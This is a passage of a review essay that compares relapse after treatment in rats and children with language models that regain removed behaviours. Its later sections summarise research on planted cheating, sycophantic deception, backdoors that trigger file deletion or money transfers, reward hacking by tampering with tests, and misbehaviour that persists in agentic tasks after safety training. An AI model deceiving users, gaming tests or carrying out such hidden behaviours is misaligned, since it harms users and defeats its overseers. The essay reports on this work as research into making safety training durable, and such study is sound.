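The laboratory results are a little more favorable, since some rat experiments did detect a small effect of longer treatment. Sweeney and Shahan (2013) found that resurgence decreased with more time in treatment, as long as the original response was not retrained in between. But they tested for resurgence repeatedly, so the animals also gained experience with losing the reinforcers for the alternative response.

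The results from rats and patients may be compatible, because six children are far too few to detect a small effect. Mitteer and colleagues still conclude that therapists need not prolong the first stage of treatment to protect against resurgence, and can start schedule thinning soon after the behavior has fallen.

This is some evidence against gradual removal, at least by this kind of treatment. If a child's requests always work during treatment, the child never experiences a request failing, however long the treatment lasts.

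### Practice with an alternative that sometimes fails

In contingency discrimination training, an animal or person in treatment switches between sessions in which the alternative behavior earns reinforcers and sessions in which nothing does. Researchers hope that a rat, for example, will learn that the first lever still doesn't work when the second, alternative lever stops working.

Earlier experiments had used rewarded and unrewarded sessions of equal length. That would be hard to justify in a clinic, where a child would spend half his treatment asking for things and not getting them. Shahan and colleagues therefore tested shorter unrewarded sessions in 49 rats, split into five groups that each had 13 treatment sessions. One group could earn pellets on the second lever in every session, while the other four could earn them in only seven. Rewarded sessions lasted 30 minutes, and the length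 of the six unrewarded sessions varied by group.

| Group (unrewarded to rewarded time) | Each unrewarded session | Resurgence when the pellets stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Always rewarded | None | Large |
| 1:6 | 5 minutes | Not reliably reduced |
| 1:2 | 15 minutes | Reduced but not eliminated |
| 1:1 | 30 minutes | Eliminated |
| Escalating | 5 minutes, rising to 30 | Eliminated |

"Eliminated" here means that pressing on the old lever did not reliably increase from the last treatment session to the first test session. With nine or ten rats per group, a small increase could have gone unnoticed, but the difference from the always-rewarded group was clear.

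The escalating schedule may be the most practical, since a child could start with very short periods in which asking goes unrewarded. But the gradual increase itself may not have helped. The escalating group's unrewarded sessions averaged 17.5 minutes, and the group did about as well as one would expect from that average. Its longest unrewarded session also came two days before the test.

Extra food for the alternative is unlikely to explain why rats that always earned pellets resurged more. They had almost twice as many rewarded sessions as the others, but the 1:6 group still resurged with only seven, the same number as the other alternating groups.

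Most of the alternating groups pressed the old lever faster in unrewarded sessions than in rewarded ones, but the total number of presses during treatment did not differ reliably between the five groups. Some groups had less session time in which to press, but the 1:1 group had exactly as much as the group that always earned pellets. The total matters for a behavior such as self-injury, where a treatment that prevented later injuries would be hard to justify if it caused more of them now. Shahan and colleagues also describe an online experiment by Smith and Greer in which people given alternating sessions made fewer target responses during treatment than people whose alternative always worked.

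The rats pressed the second lever less often in total, but they soon pressed it quickly again whenever it worked. So the drop should be less worrying for a therapist than it might seem. A child who asks less often when asking doesn't work, and starts again when it does, would be coping well.

Alternating sessions have reduced resurgence in several other experiments, and as few as three cycles can be enough. Browning and Shahan (2021), in *Examination of alternative-response discrimination training and resurgence in rats*, cite Sweeney and Shahan's work as an exception.

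These results suggest that the training works by broadening suppression rather than by weakening the old learning. In every group, the old lever went unrewarded in all 13 treatment sessions and the rats pressed it about equally often in total, so they had similar experience of it not working. The groups differed in how long they had spent with neither lever working, which was also the condition in the test. Moving trained rats to a new box would be a harder test, because the old pressing might still return there if they had learned only about the absence of pellets.

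It is too early to say whether the training works as well for children. Rutgers' *Study of Behavioral Treatments to Reduce Problem Behavior and Aggression in Children* is comparing it with a traditional treatment. The trial is meant to include 30 children aged 3 to 17 and was still recruiting in April 2026. Auburn University's *A Single-Arm Pilot Trial for Mitigating Relapse of Severe Problem Behavior* is a broader test of whether children can keep using skills such as asking and waiting with new people, in new places and under new schedules. Every child in the Auburn trial receives the treatment, so it can't show whether they would have kept these skills without it.

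### Signals that show when requests work

Another approach is to tell the child in advance that asking will not work. Therapists already do this with green and red cards during schedule thinning, and two studies have tested whether the red card also prevents resurgence.

Browning and Shahan describe a 2016 study in which Fuhrman and others treated two children with and without the cards. When requests stopped working, the children showed much less destructive behavior if the red card was present. But they had earned fewer reinforcers for asking in the treatment with cards, so they lost less reward when requests stopped working, and that could have reduced resurgence by itself.

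Fisher, Fuhrman and colleagues (2020) removed this problem in *Mitigating resurgence of destructive behavior using the discriminative stimuli*. They first taught children what the cards meant, then ran the same treatment in two settings, reinforcing requests at equal rates in both. One setting used the green card during treatment and the red card during the test, while the other used no cards. Resurgence was again much lower with the red card. Mitteer and colleagues add that destructive responses with the signals were often few enough to be acceptable in clinical treatment, so this success does not depend on measuring resurgence as a proportion of baseline.

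The card gave the children a reason not to act on what they had learned about destructive behavior, at least while they could see it. It cannot have removed that learning, because the same children's destructive behavior returned more strongly when the card was absent.

Browning and Shahan tried to reproduce the effect in rats. In the first experiment, five rats learned to press one lever for food. That lever then stopped working, and a second one worked only during one of two signals, either a steady light and tone or a flashing light and pulsing tone. The signals alternated about every minute for 25 sessions. By the end, the rats had learned to tell the signals apart and pressed the second lever much more during the one for food.

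The researchers then stopped the food altogether and kept alternating the signals. The no-food signal did not keep the rats from returning to the first lever. This may have been because the food signal had also become unreliable, which never happened in the tests with children. But the no-food signal failed again in a second experiment, which included tests with each signal alone and with no signals.

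Differences in training may explain why the rats' results differed from the children's. Therapists had gradually lengthened the children's red-card periods, while the rats' no-food periods always averaged about a minute. A child who has already waited through long red periods may find the test more familiar. This is a guess, because no experiment described here directly varied the training.

The tests with children also leave out unplanned refusals, though many refusals are of this kind. A caregiver who expects to be busy can show the red card, but the green card may still be showing when the phone rings or the battery dies. The researchers tested only the red card and no card, so their results do not show what happens when the green card is showing and no reward comes.

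### More than one way to ask

If one request fails, a child who knows another might try it before hitting. In an early experiment, three adults with developmental disabilities showed less resurgence after learning several alternative responses than after learning one. Later studies had mixed results. One found less resurgence when extra responses were available but had not been taught. However, those responses looked much like the target response, so participants may have confused the two.

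Loder-Lafferty, Zangrillo and colleagues (2025) tested the idea with eight children in four pairs in *The Impact of Teaching Multiple Responses on Resurgence of Target Behavior*. One child in each pair learned three ways to ask, such as handing over a card, pressing a button that spoke or using a speech app, while the other child learned only one. The researchers tried to give both children in a pair the same number of reinforcers for asking, then stopped reinforcing any request for three sessions.

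The behavior returned in three of the four children who knew three requests and in two of the four who knew one. In the first test session, it averaged 1.05 times its baseline rate in the children who knew three requests and 1.82 times in those who knew one. Over all three sessions, the average was higher in the children who knew three, at about 1.7 times baseline compared with 0.9. Neither comparison is strong evidence, because half the children showed little or no target behavior in the test, and in two pairs a child's speech device was broken after the first session.

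The second pair has the same baseline problem. The boy who had learned three requests averaged 3.3 target responses a minute in the test, slightly fewer than the other boy's 3.8. But his baseline rate had been only about half as high, so his behavior returned to 4.5 times baseline, compared with 2.7 times for the other boy.

The extra requests may still be useful. In three of the four pairs, the child who knew several asked more persistently in the first session. Those who went on to show the target behavior also took longer to do so, 35 seconds on average compared with 12, although with five children this could easily be chance. None of them used all three requests. If there is a benefit, it probably comes from giving the child something else to try, which would delay the old behavior without weakening what the child had learned about it.

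### Extinction in several places

Teaching a child more ways to ask is meant to help when asking fails, but a child can also relapse because he is in a new place. Carrying out extinction in several places is one way to prepare for this.

*Effects of extinction in multiple contexts on renewal of instrumental responses* (Bernal-Gamboa, Nieto and Uengoer, 2017) describes an experiment in which rats learned to press a lever for food in context A. Half then had extinction in one other context and half in three. Using three contexts eliminated renewal when the rats were tested in a new context, but had no detectable effect when they returned to A.

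This difference helps to show how the extra contexts worked. In the Rescorla-Wagner model, each new room starts without a safety signal, so extinction there should weaken the old learning further. If extinction in one room leaves half the original strength, a second room would leave a quarter and a third an eighth. The rats should then press less everywhere, including in A. Under context theory, the rats learn not to press in a wider range of places, so a new room is more likely to resemble one of them. Room A still has its own history of food, so pressing should still return there. The result fits context theory better, although pressing in A may have returned too strongly for a modest weakening to show.

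Paskewitz and colleagues describe a similar reduction in fear when extinction took place in three contexts and the test in another. They also note that exposure therapy, in which people repeatedly face what they fear, works better when it takes place in several contexts. However, the results with rats suggest that for a child who learned to hit at home, sessions in a clinic, a park and a library might help at his grandmother's house but do little in his own living room.

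### Reminders of extinction

A reminder cue, such as a sound present during extinction, is easier to take to new places than the room where treatment happened. Browning and Shahan note that such a cue can reduce renewal and spontaneous recovery, and also reinstatement in rats. In one study, Trask played rats a tone while the old response went unrewarded and an alternative earned food. Playing the tone again later reduced resurgence, whether or not the rats had to press a lever to hear it. Not every experiment with reminder cues has succeeded.

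Reminders also affect what people expect. In *Reminder Cues Modulate the Renewal Effect in Human Predictive Learning*, 46 people learned to stop predicting stomach trouble in context B. During the test, one group received a cue from the original learning and the other received a cue from extinction. The group with the original-learning cue predicted trouble more often in a new context than in B. Because there was no group without a cue, the experiment cannot show how much the extinction cue reduced renewal and how much the original-learning cue increased it.

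If a reminder of treatment keeps the behavior from returning, that is good evidence that treatment suppressed the old learning rather than erased it. The reminder adds no further extinction before the test, so it isn't obvious how it could weaken the old learning. It probably makes the newer learning easier to retrieve. For example, a child could carry a wristband from the clinic to his grandmother's house, but the problem might return if he lost it.

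### Attempts to weaken the old learning directly

Some procedures aim to deepen extinction. One presents two signals together without a reward, after each has come to predict one. If an animal expects more from the pair than from either signal alone, it should be more surprised when nothing comes. In the Rescorla-Wagner model, that surprise should weaken each signal's link to reward more than presenting it alone would.

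*The effects of compound stimulus extinction and inhibition of noradrenaline reuptake* reports a test in 12 rats that had worked for alcohol. In the last extinction session, the rats were presented with one signal as part of a pair and another alone, six times each. As expected, they pressed more for the pair than for the single signal. A week later, they pressed less for the signal from the pair than for the one extinguished alone. This difference was similar in the training and extinction contexts.

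That makes it more likely to have weakened the original learning than extinction in several places, which did not help when rats returned to the training context. A general loss of interest cannot explain the result either, because the same rats pressed more for the other signal. But stronger inhibition of the treated signal could also have carried over between contexts. Testing how fast the rats relearned each signal would add evidence, but it could not settle whether the original learning was weakened or inhibited.

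Surprisingly, extra shocks during extinction can reduce renewal. Paskewitz and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats received some shocks without the tone while they were learning that the tone was now harmless, and then showed less fear of it when they returned to the training room. In the model, the shocks keep the extinction room from becoming a safety signal, so the tone's own association with shock has to weaken more. Consistent with this, the rats were also slower to learn to fear the tone again.

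However, the rats were also slower to learn to fear a new signal. They had no earlier fear of that signal, so a weakened memory of the tone cannot explain the whole effect. They may have learned that shocks had little to do with signals. If so, their slow relearning would be a poor measure of how much of the original fear had gone.

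## Language models that regain a removed behavior after further training

Relearning speed is hard to interpret in animals, partly because a rat that has learned a behavior cannot be returned to its untrained state for comparison. With language models, researchers can save a copy before the model learns the behavior, then give that copy the same retraining as the model from which they removed it. If the copy learns just as fast, quick relearning is not evidence that the old learning survived. Few experiments have made full use of this comparison.

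### Weights, fine-tuning and unlearning

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its weights, the billions of numbers that determine which token is likely to come next, hold everything it has learned. During pretraining, the longest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of examples.

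In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to copy finished answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Reinforcement learning is closer to how a rat learns to press a lever, but researchers who test whether a behavior returns mostly use supervised fine-tuning. A model's weights stay the same between training sessions, so a model left alone for a month cannot show spontaneous recovery.

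Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), defines the goal as making the model's probability of giving each possible answer as close as possible to that of a model trained from scratch without those data. This definition covers only a model's answers, so a model that kept the data but never produced answers that reflected them would meet it.

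The survey therefore also sorts methods by their intended effect. Some are meant to remove the information. The main example is gradient ascent, which reverses the usual training so that each step makes the unwanted text less likely. Others are meant only to suppress the output, for example by training the model to answer "I don't know" or by adding instructions to the prompt. But Ren and colleagues discuss growing evidence that many methods meant to remove information work more like suppression.

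### A planted habit of following wrong hints

In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to follow hints to wrong answers, eliminated the behavior and then tried to bring it back. They used GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with about 20 billion weights that anyone can download and train further. They taught it the behavior with 2,000 multiple-choice questions and worked answers. In 80% of the questions, a hint, such as a snippet of grading code or a claim that a Stanford professor had chosen a particular option, pointed to a wrong option. The worked answers to those questions included a passage about noticing the hint and deciding to follow it, then continued as if there had been no hint and ended with the wrong option.

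The researchers tested the model on 200 new questions, each with and without a hint. Among the questions it answered correctly without a hint, they counted how often the hint made it switch to the wrong option. This cheating rate rose from 26% before the training to 70% after.

To eliminate the habit, the researchers used 1,000 other questions with misleading hints, this time paired with sound reasoning and the true answer. This most closely resembles differential reinforcement of alternative behavior, because the hint remains but the model learns a different response to it. Supervised fine-tuning reduced cheating to 6%. Reinforcement learning, which scored the true answer +1 and the hinted one −1, reduced it to 7%. Gradient ascent left it at 45%.

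The researchers suspected that ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model too little practice at recovering from a bad start, because a partly treated model rarely starts an answer badly. Their method, PEARL, saves answers from the cheating model, cuts them off at random points and rewards the model for finishing them correctly. It reduced cheating to 2%.

They then retrained the treated models in two ways. One used the original 2,000 cheating examples, and the other used 6,000 mathematics and programming problems with worked solutions, which had nothing to do with hints. The table shows the cheating rate averaged over three runs.

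| Treatment | Before retraining | After 500 old examples | After 2,000 old examples | After 6,000 unrelated examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

PEARL's advantage does not seem to come only from exposure to unfinished bad answers. Another treatment used the same answers but gave the model a correction to copy, and cheating rose to 35% after training on the 2,000 old examples.

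In a small check with 30 questions, the researchers also looked at the model's reasoning before its final answer. Before treatment, even when the final answer was correct, the reasoning pointed to the hinted option 33% of the time. After any of the treatments, it did so at most 7% of the time, so the treatments had changed the reasoning as well as the final answer.

### What the hint results can and cannot establish

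Retraining on the old examples resembles reacquisition, so the main question is whether the model relearns faster than it first learned. He and colleagues do not report how the original model responds to the same retraining. The first training is a poor substitute for that comparison because it went through the 2,000 examples three times and updated the weights about 190 times, while the retraining went through them once and made about 16 updates. The rise to 36% could therefore be fast or slow relearning.

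Further training on unrelated problems has no exact counterpart in animal research. It is a little like renewal, because nothing rewards the old behavior, but renewal changes the animal's surroundings, whereas this test changes the model itself. A rough equivalent would be teaching a rat a new maze and finding that it had gone back to pressing a lever.

This return seems more revealing, since the unrelated problems could not have taught the model to follow hints. But the original model already followed hints 26% of the time, so the rise from 6% to 11% might be a partial return to that tendency and not to the planted habit.

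Testing whether the planted habit survived requires a never-trained control, a copy of the original model that never learned the habit but gets everything else, including the treatment and the retraining. If the control's cheating also rose to about 11%, the return of cheating in the trained model would not be evidence that the habit had survived. The control needs the treatment too because the treatment may itself make later learning easier or harder.

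Results also varied with the model. After supervised fine-tuning, the smaller Qwen3-4B cheated 3.9% of the time, and unrelated training raised that only to 4.5%. Supervised fine-tuning withstood training on the 2,000 old examples better than PEARL did. Further training can also largely remove a planted habit. Reinforcement learning alone left this model cheating 75% of the time, but training on the unrelated problems then cut the rate to 5%.

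### Broad misbehavior after training on insecure code

The same researchers also studied misbehavior that did not depend on a hint. They fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on 6,000 programming answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. When a user mentioned being bored, for example, it suggested taking expired medications. Another AI model graded 800 answers to eight open-ended questions and judged 29.5% of them misaligned, compared with 1.5% for the original model.

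This model had no hint to target, so the researchers treated it with 500 general questions paired with safe, helpful answers. Misbehavior fell to between 1% and 4%, depending on the method. They then retrained the treated models on the insecure code, repeating the 6,000 examples up to three times. This time they gave the original model the same training.

| Model | Before the insecure code | After 2,000 examples | After 18,000 examples |
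|---|---|---|---|
| Original, never trained on insecure code | 1.5% | 13.3% | 26.5% |
| Treated with supervised fine-tuning | 3.8% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| Treated with reinforcement learning | 3.2% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| Treated with PEARL | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% |

The reinforcement learning and PEARL models in this table also had a short round of supervised fine-tuning first. PEARL learned from scores from the same AI model that graded the final answers, which might have made its results look better than they were, but three other AI graders put its final rate at 0.5% or lower.

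These models showed no savings. All three relearned the behavior more slowly than the original model first learned it. However, they had also received safety training that the original model lacked, which could have slowed them down whether or not the old learning survived. A better control would be a copy of the original model given the 500 safe answers but no insecure code before the test. If that copy learned the behavior even more slowly than the treated models did, some of the old learning had probably survived in the treated models.

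Broad misbehavior did not return after training on the 6,000 unrelated problems. It fell from 3.6% to 0.9% in the model treated with supervised fine-tuning and stayed below 1% in the others. This fits the idea that unrelated training moves a model back toward its original behavior, because the original GPT-OSS-20B often followed hints but almost never misbehaved broadly. The smaller Qwen model fits this idea less well, because its cheating rate ended at 4% to 5% in the unrelated-training test, whichever of the three treatments it had received, far below its original 20%.

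### Deception that returned after ten examples

The habits in those experiments were artificial, but Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, studied deception that two reasoning models, QwQ and a version of DeepSeek-R1, already showed. Most tests began with an instruction that the model's main goal was to keep the user happy by agreeing. The user then suggested a wrong answer to a factual question. The researchers counted the response as deceptive if the model endorsed that answer but did not give it when asked neutrally. QwQ did this on 67% of the test questions and R1 on 50%.

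One treatment trained each model to answer under pressure the same way it had answered the neutral question. Deception fell to 0.7% in QwQ and 2.5% in R1, but the models also began to ignore legitimate instructions. When asked to keep 30 secrets, such as a surprise party, each model kept only 2, down from 27 and 28 before treatment. The researchers therefore developed PACT, which adds a sentence to the model's reasoning that acknowledges the pressure and declines to give in to it. PACT also includes practice at following harmless instructions. With PACT, deception was about as low as with the first treatment, and the models kept 28 and 25 secrets.

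Neither treatment withstood much retraining. Ten deceptive answers, shown once each, were enough to bring most of the behavior back. An automatic text check on other questions gave these rates for PACT:

| Model | Before treatment | After treatment | After ten deceptive answers to new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | 71% | 3% | 72% |
| R1 | 63% | 7% | 78% |

The text check counts some answers that are not deceptive on a closer reading, but an audit of samples confirmed that most of the measured return of deception was real. The ten answers came from questions that had not appeared in the treatment, so the models had regained a general habit.

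The deception returned under conditions like those of reacquisition, but harmless retraining did not bring it back. After 100 training steps on honest answers to related questions, the models that had received the simpler treatment remained at deception rates of 2% and 6%.

Tang and Khanna also gave the original models ten deceptive answers, to see how fast untreated models would learn the habit. Since these models already deceived on most questions, the researchers looked only at the questions the models had answered honestly. QwQ then deceived on 44% of these and R1 on 31%. These rates are much lower than the treated models' rates, which suggests that relearning was faster than learning.

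The comparison is uneven, though, because the original models had been honest on those questions despite the pressure. Those were probably the questions where it was hardest to make a model give in, while the treated models' rates also include easier ones. Testing both on the same questions would help, but it would be better still to compare the treated models with a model that had never learned to deceive. Even that model might learn to deceive quickly here, because the instruction already tells it to agree with the user and ten examples may be enough to teach it to obey.

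Tang and Khanna also found that, after the simpler treatment, a classifier reading the models' internal activity could still tell pressured prompts from neutral ones with 93% to 99% accuracy. The main change was a shift in the opposite direction in the later layers. They think a few training steps can cancel this shift, which would explain why the behavior returned so quickly. The shift resembles a brain circuit that holds fear back while the original learning remains.

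But recognizing pressure is different from giving in to it, and a model also has to read its instructions to keep a secret. Another classifier, trained to predict on which questions the original model would give in to pressure, did little better than chance. The measurements therefore don't show whether the link from pressure to deception survived.

Simulating relearning during treatment can make the treatment more durable. With this addition to the simpler treatment, training on ten of the old deceptive answers raised the deception rate to only 4% in QwQ and 11% in R1. After training on 25, the rate was 86% in QwQ and 24% in R1. Another drawback was that the models considered the user even less in their reasoning.

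### Forgotten names that came back after harmless training

Experiments on whether a model follows hints or flatters users need careful controls, because any model could learn to do either. But a model has almost no chance of guessing a made-up name it has never seen. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) took a model that had learned facts about 200 fictitious authors, made it unlearn 10 of those authors, and checked whether it could still give their full names.

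They then fine-tuned it on one of two harmless sets of questions. One set contained questions about other facts, such as the forgotten authors' birthplaces or awards. The other contained questions asking for full names in much the same words as before, but only for authors the model was supposed to remember.

Training on similarly worded questions about different authors brought back far more of the forgotten names than training on questions about the same authors. When the names had been unlearned with 50 steps of gradient ascent, the questions about different authors restored some of them after only a few updates. The questions about the same authors restored none, even though many of those questions contained the names. The pattern was similar with two other unlearning methods.

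The researchers measured how alike two sentences were with

Sim = 1 − d/L,

where d is the smallest number of letters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one sentence into the other, and L is the length of the longer one. For example, "cat" becomes "cart" with one insertion, so their similarity is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The average similarity to the forgotten questions was 0.45 for the similarly worded set and 0.23 for the set about the same authors.

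Unlearning had suppressed the standard phrasing of the answer, such as "The full name of the author is", more than the name itself. Once the harmless examples restored the phrasing, the model could give the name again. This has no close match in animal experiments. In a resurgence experiment, rewarding presses on a second lever usually reduces pressing on the first, whereas here practice on one set of questions brought back the answers to another.

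Yoon's team also ran the control that the hint experiment lacked. They took a model trained only on the other 190 authors and fine-tuned it on the same two sets. It never produced a forgotten name in up to 47 training steps. The names that the unlearned model produced must therefore have come from its earlier training, which is strong evidence that unlearning had left them in the weights. The control model did not go through unlearning, but that hardly matters here, since unlearning could not have taught it names it had never seen.

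The wording of the questions may not fully explain the recovery. Unlearning can damage a model's general ability to answer questions, so some of the recovery may come from repairing that damage. Earlier work had reported that training on a closely related topic restored the most knowledge, but Yoon and colleagues point out that some models in that work had received more training than others. When they compared models over the same number of steps, meaningless Latin filler text restored answers about Harry Potter almost as well as passages about him did.

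The researchers had more success when they reworded the target questions in many ways before unlearning them. After 50 unlearning steps, the similarly worded questions no longer brought back any names, and the model also remembered more about the other authors. This may be closer to removal, but the evidence is weak because a different kind of retraining might still bring the names back.

### Learning that had never shown

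A behavior can appear after harmless training even if no one had previously removed it. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models on 1,000 documents about a fictitious character with two traits, mixed with ordinary web text. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. Training on the Ducky documents did not make the models show either trait.

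The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 answers that explained science in the rubber-duck style and never mentioned friendship. The models also began to discourage friendships. Across three characters and two models, the second trait appeared in 23% to 93% of answers to questions designed to bring it out. Control models that had the same fine-tuning but had never seen the documents did not show it. The trait therefore came from the documents, even though the models had not shown it before the fine-tuning.

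The effect was also fairly specific. When the researchers trained one of the models on a similar but different trait, such as explaining science like a schoolteacher, the second trait appeared in at most 10% of answers. In another experiment, one set of documents linked Ducky's style to discouraging friendships, and another set linked discouraging friendships to recommending whisky. After training on the rubber-duck style alone, the model recommended whisky in 64% of answers, although no document mentioned both the style and whisky.

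The closest behavioral procedure is sensory preconditioning. An animal first experiences a light and a tone together, with no consequence, and then learns that the light predicts a shock. It may then fear the tone too, although the tone never came before a shock. As with Pavlov's dogs, whose extinction training continued after they had stopped salivating, learning can go undetected when the response rate is zero. These results also make it harder to call any retraining unrelated to the removed behavior, because a researcher may not know which behaviors a model has come to associate.

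### Suppression during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to prevent learning from the start instead of undoing it later. They pretrained small language models and used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. First they filtered out the most strongly medical documents, which made up 20% of the training text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they ran one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents.

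To test the result, they fine-tuned each model on medical articles until it predicted such text as well as a model pretrained on everything. The table shows how many millions of tokens this took.

| Pretraining and treatment | Smallest model (113 million weights) | Largest model (about 1 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering only | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Filtering, then unlearning after pretraining | 0.17 | 0.15 |
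| Filtering, with suppression during pretraining | 0.39 | 2.09 |

Suppression during pretraining made the largest model about 20 times slower to learn medicine than filtering alone did. It had little effect on how well the model predicted general text, but did somewhat more damage to the model's knowledge of biology, the subject closest to medicine. The protection was still modest in absolute terms, since the 2.09 million tokens the model needed to learn medicine are only about 0.01% of the text used to pretrain it.

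This experiment tested knowledge, and there was no established behavior to bring back, but it shows why slow relearning is a poor measure of how much a treatment has removed. The suppressed model learned much more slowly than the filtered model, which had seen very little medical text, so the suppressed model had evidently acquired something that interfered with learning medicine. The safety training in the insecure-code experiment may have had a similar effect. If so, PEARL's final rate of 1.7% is weak evidence of whether the old misbehavior was still there.

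## Artificial agents in which training confined or hid a behavior instead of removing it

A trained agent may go back to an old behavior without retraining because its input has changed, much as a rat may when it returns to an old box. The simplest examples are simulated animals, because researchers can put them through the same phases as a rat.

### A simulated rat in red and white light

Walther, Diekmann and colleagues (2021), in *Context-dependent extinction learning emerging from raw sensory inputs*, placed a small robot with a panoramic camera in a virtual T-maze. Each camera image was a strip of 30 colored pixels. The robot lost 1 point for every step and gained 1 for reaching the end of either arm. In the first 300 trials, under red light, reaching the end of the left arm earned 10 extra points. The next 300 trials were under white light, without the extra points. The last 300 were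 under red light again, still without the extra points. The robot received no separate signal that the context had changed.

The robot learned by estimating Q(S, A), the total reward it could expect after making move A from position S. After each step it corrected the estimate:

Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α[R + γ max Q(S′, a) − Q(S, A)]

R is the reward for the step, S′ is the next position, and max Q(S′, a) is the value of the best move from there. α sets how fast the agent learns, and γ makes later rewards count for less. The last step into the left arm earned 10 points in training and 0 in extinction, so if α were 0.1, the first visit without the points would lower a value of 10 to 9. A neural network computed these values from the camera image, so lowering the value of a left turn in white light could also lower it in red light.

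The robot kept choosing the left arm for about the first 50 extinction trials and then gradually lost its preference. When the red light came back, it chose left 59% more often than at the end of extinction. In the rat experiment that the simulation copied, the increase was 108%. The robot also showed ABC renewal under mixtures of red and blue light, but this was weaker than ABA renewal, especially when the mixture contained less red.

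In a second maze, the robot had to reach a goal without crossing a zone where it received shocks. During extinction it learned to cut through the zone, but it went around again when the red light returned. It then learned that the zone was harmless in red light too, and the renewed avoidance faded.

The old behavior survived because of the robot's memory, which stored its last 5,000 steps and supplied random samples of them for training. During extinction, these samples mixed highly rewarded left turns in red light with poorly rewarded ones in white light, so the network had to learn different values for left turns under the two colors. Its upper layers had barely distinguished the colors at the end of the first phase, but did so by the end of extinction. When Walther and colleagues cut the memory to 150 steps, the old left turns soon dropped out of it. Extinction was faster, and the behavior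 did not renew.

The same learning rule could thus preserve a behavior or overwrite it, depending on whether training still included the old experiences. This also limits the comparison with rats, because replayed experiences in effect kept rewarding the robot for left turns in red light throughout extinction. Rats may replay old experiences too, but experimenters don't fix the proportion.

Renewal was reliable only when the robot made about 25% to 35% of its moves at random. With fewer random moves, it kept following its old route throughout extinction, so there was little to renew. *Global remapping emerges as the mechanism for renewal of context-dependent behavior* also reports ABA renewal, in a more complex agent that moved through a three-dimensional maze.

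### Habits that need a trigger

A backdoor is a behavior that a language model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input. In 2024, Hubinger and others described "sleeper agents", models with harmful backdoors that could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which a model practices on inputs chosen to provoke misbehavior. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) says in its summary of this work that adversarial training may have taught the models to recognize the trigger better instead of dropping the behavior. Such a model would look safer in any test that used a slightly wrong trigger.

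Huang and colleagues planted backdoors in Qwen3-8B, a small open model that they tested as an assistant able to handle files, email and bank transfers. The trigger might be the name Reykjavik or a request in French, and the response might be deleting a file or sending money. The model gave the planted response almost every time the trigger appeared and never without it.

The researchers then simulated a defender who does not know the trigger and so cannot train against it directly. They planted a second backdoor with a trigger they knew, then trained the model to behave normally when that trigger appeared. They hoped the original backdoor would disappear as a side effect.

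Over 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor alone eliminated about 56% of the original backdoors. In some of the other cases, the old trigger set off the new response. In the rest, the old response survived partly or completely. Training against the second backdoor then removed almost all the original responses that remained. The original response fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs when the model learned to ignore the known trigger and do the user's task, and in 14 of 18 runs when it learned to mention the trigger and decline the harmful action.

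Whether planting a second backdoor removed the original depended partly on the triggers. When both were of the same type, such as two place names, the original response never survived intact. Planting another backdoor worked less often in models with two to four original backdoors, eliminating only 28 of 78 (36%). But training directly against one of the original backdoors also removed 52 of the 60 others checked.

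These tests are more demanding than tests on ordinary prompts because the researchers presented the original trigger, which is equivalent to putting the rat back in box A. However, all the experiments used one small model, and the researchers did not vary the learning rate or training schedule.

Traces of the backdoor also remained in one cleaned model, whose middle layers still favored words connected with the old trigger although its final answer was harmless. That does not show that the link from trigger to action survived, just as a model's recognizing pressure did not show that it would still deceive. A better test would be to retrain the cleaned model on a few of the original backdoor examples and compare it with a control model that had never been trained on them before.

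### Safety training in chat and behavior in agentic tasks

Misbehavior can become tied to a context without anyone planting a trigger. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic reported on models that had learned reward hacking, or earning a high score without doing the intended task, for example by tampering with a program's tests. These models also began to misbehave in unrelated tasks.

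*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that later safety training on chat-style prompts reduced the models' misbehavior to zero in chat-style tests. In some agentic tests, where a model uses tools to carry out a task, up to 70% of the earlier misbehavior remained.

This resembles renewal fairly closely. The models learned to misbehave in programming tasks, the safety training took place in a different setting, and much of its effect did not carry over to tests more like the programming tasks. One difference is that a rat in an ABA experiment stops pressing the lever before the experimenter moves it back to the original setting, while the models may never have stopped misbehaving in agentic tasks.

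The team also tested inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that the unwanted behavior is allowed, in the hope that the model will learn to hack when it has permission instead of learning to break rules generally. Inoculation prompting cut the broader misbehavior by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic began to use it in training Claude. In a less effective variant, the researchers rewrote finished attempts to include the permission and trained a model to copy them. That model still misbehaved, especially in agentic tests.

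Reward hacking does not always lead to the broader misbehavior. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment with four open models at the UK AI Security Institute. When the prompts described the hacks but asked the models not to use them, all four still learned to use them in most runs. Other misbehavior was inconsistent. One model, which had learned about the hacks from invented documents, framed a colleague in 65% of trials of one test, but its average rate of misbehavior across all the tests was 12.8%. These experiments examined how the misbehavior arises, so they are not evidence for or against the 70% figure.

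### Prompts that resemble the old training data

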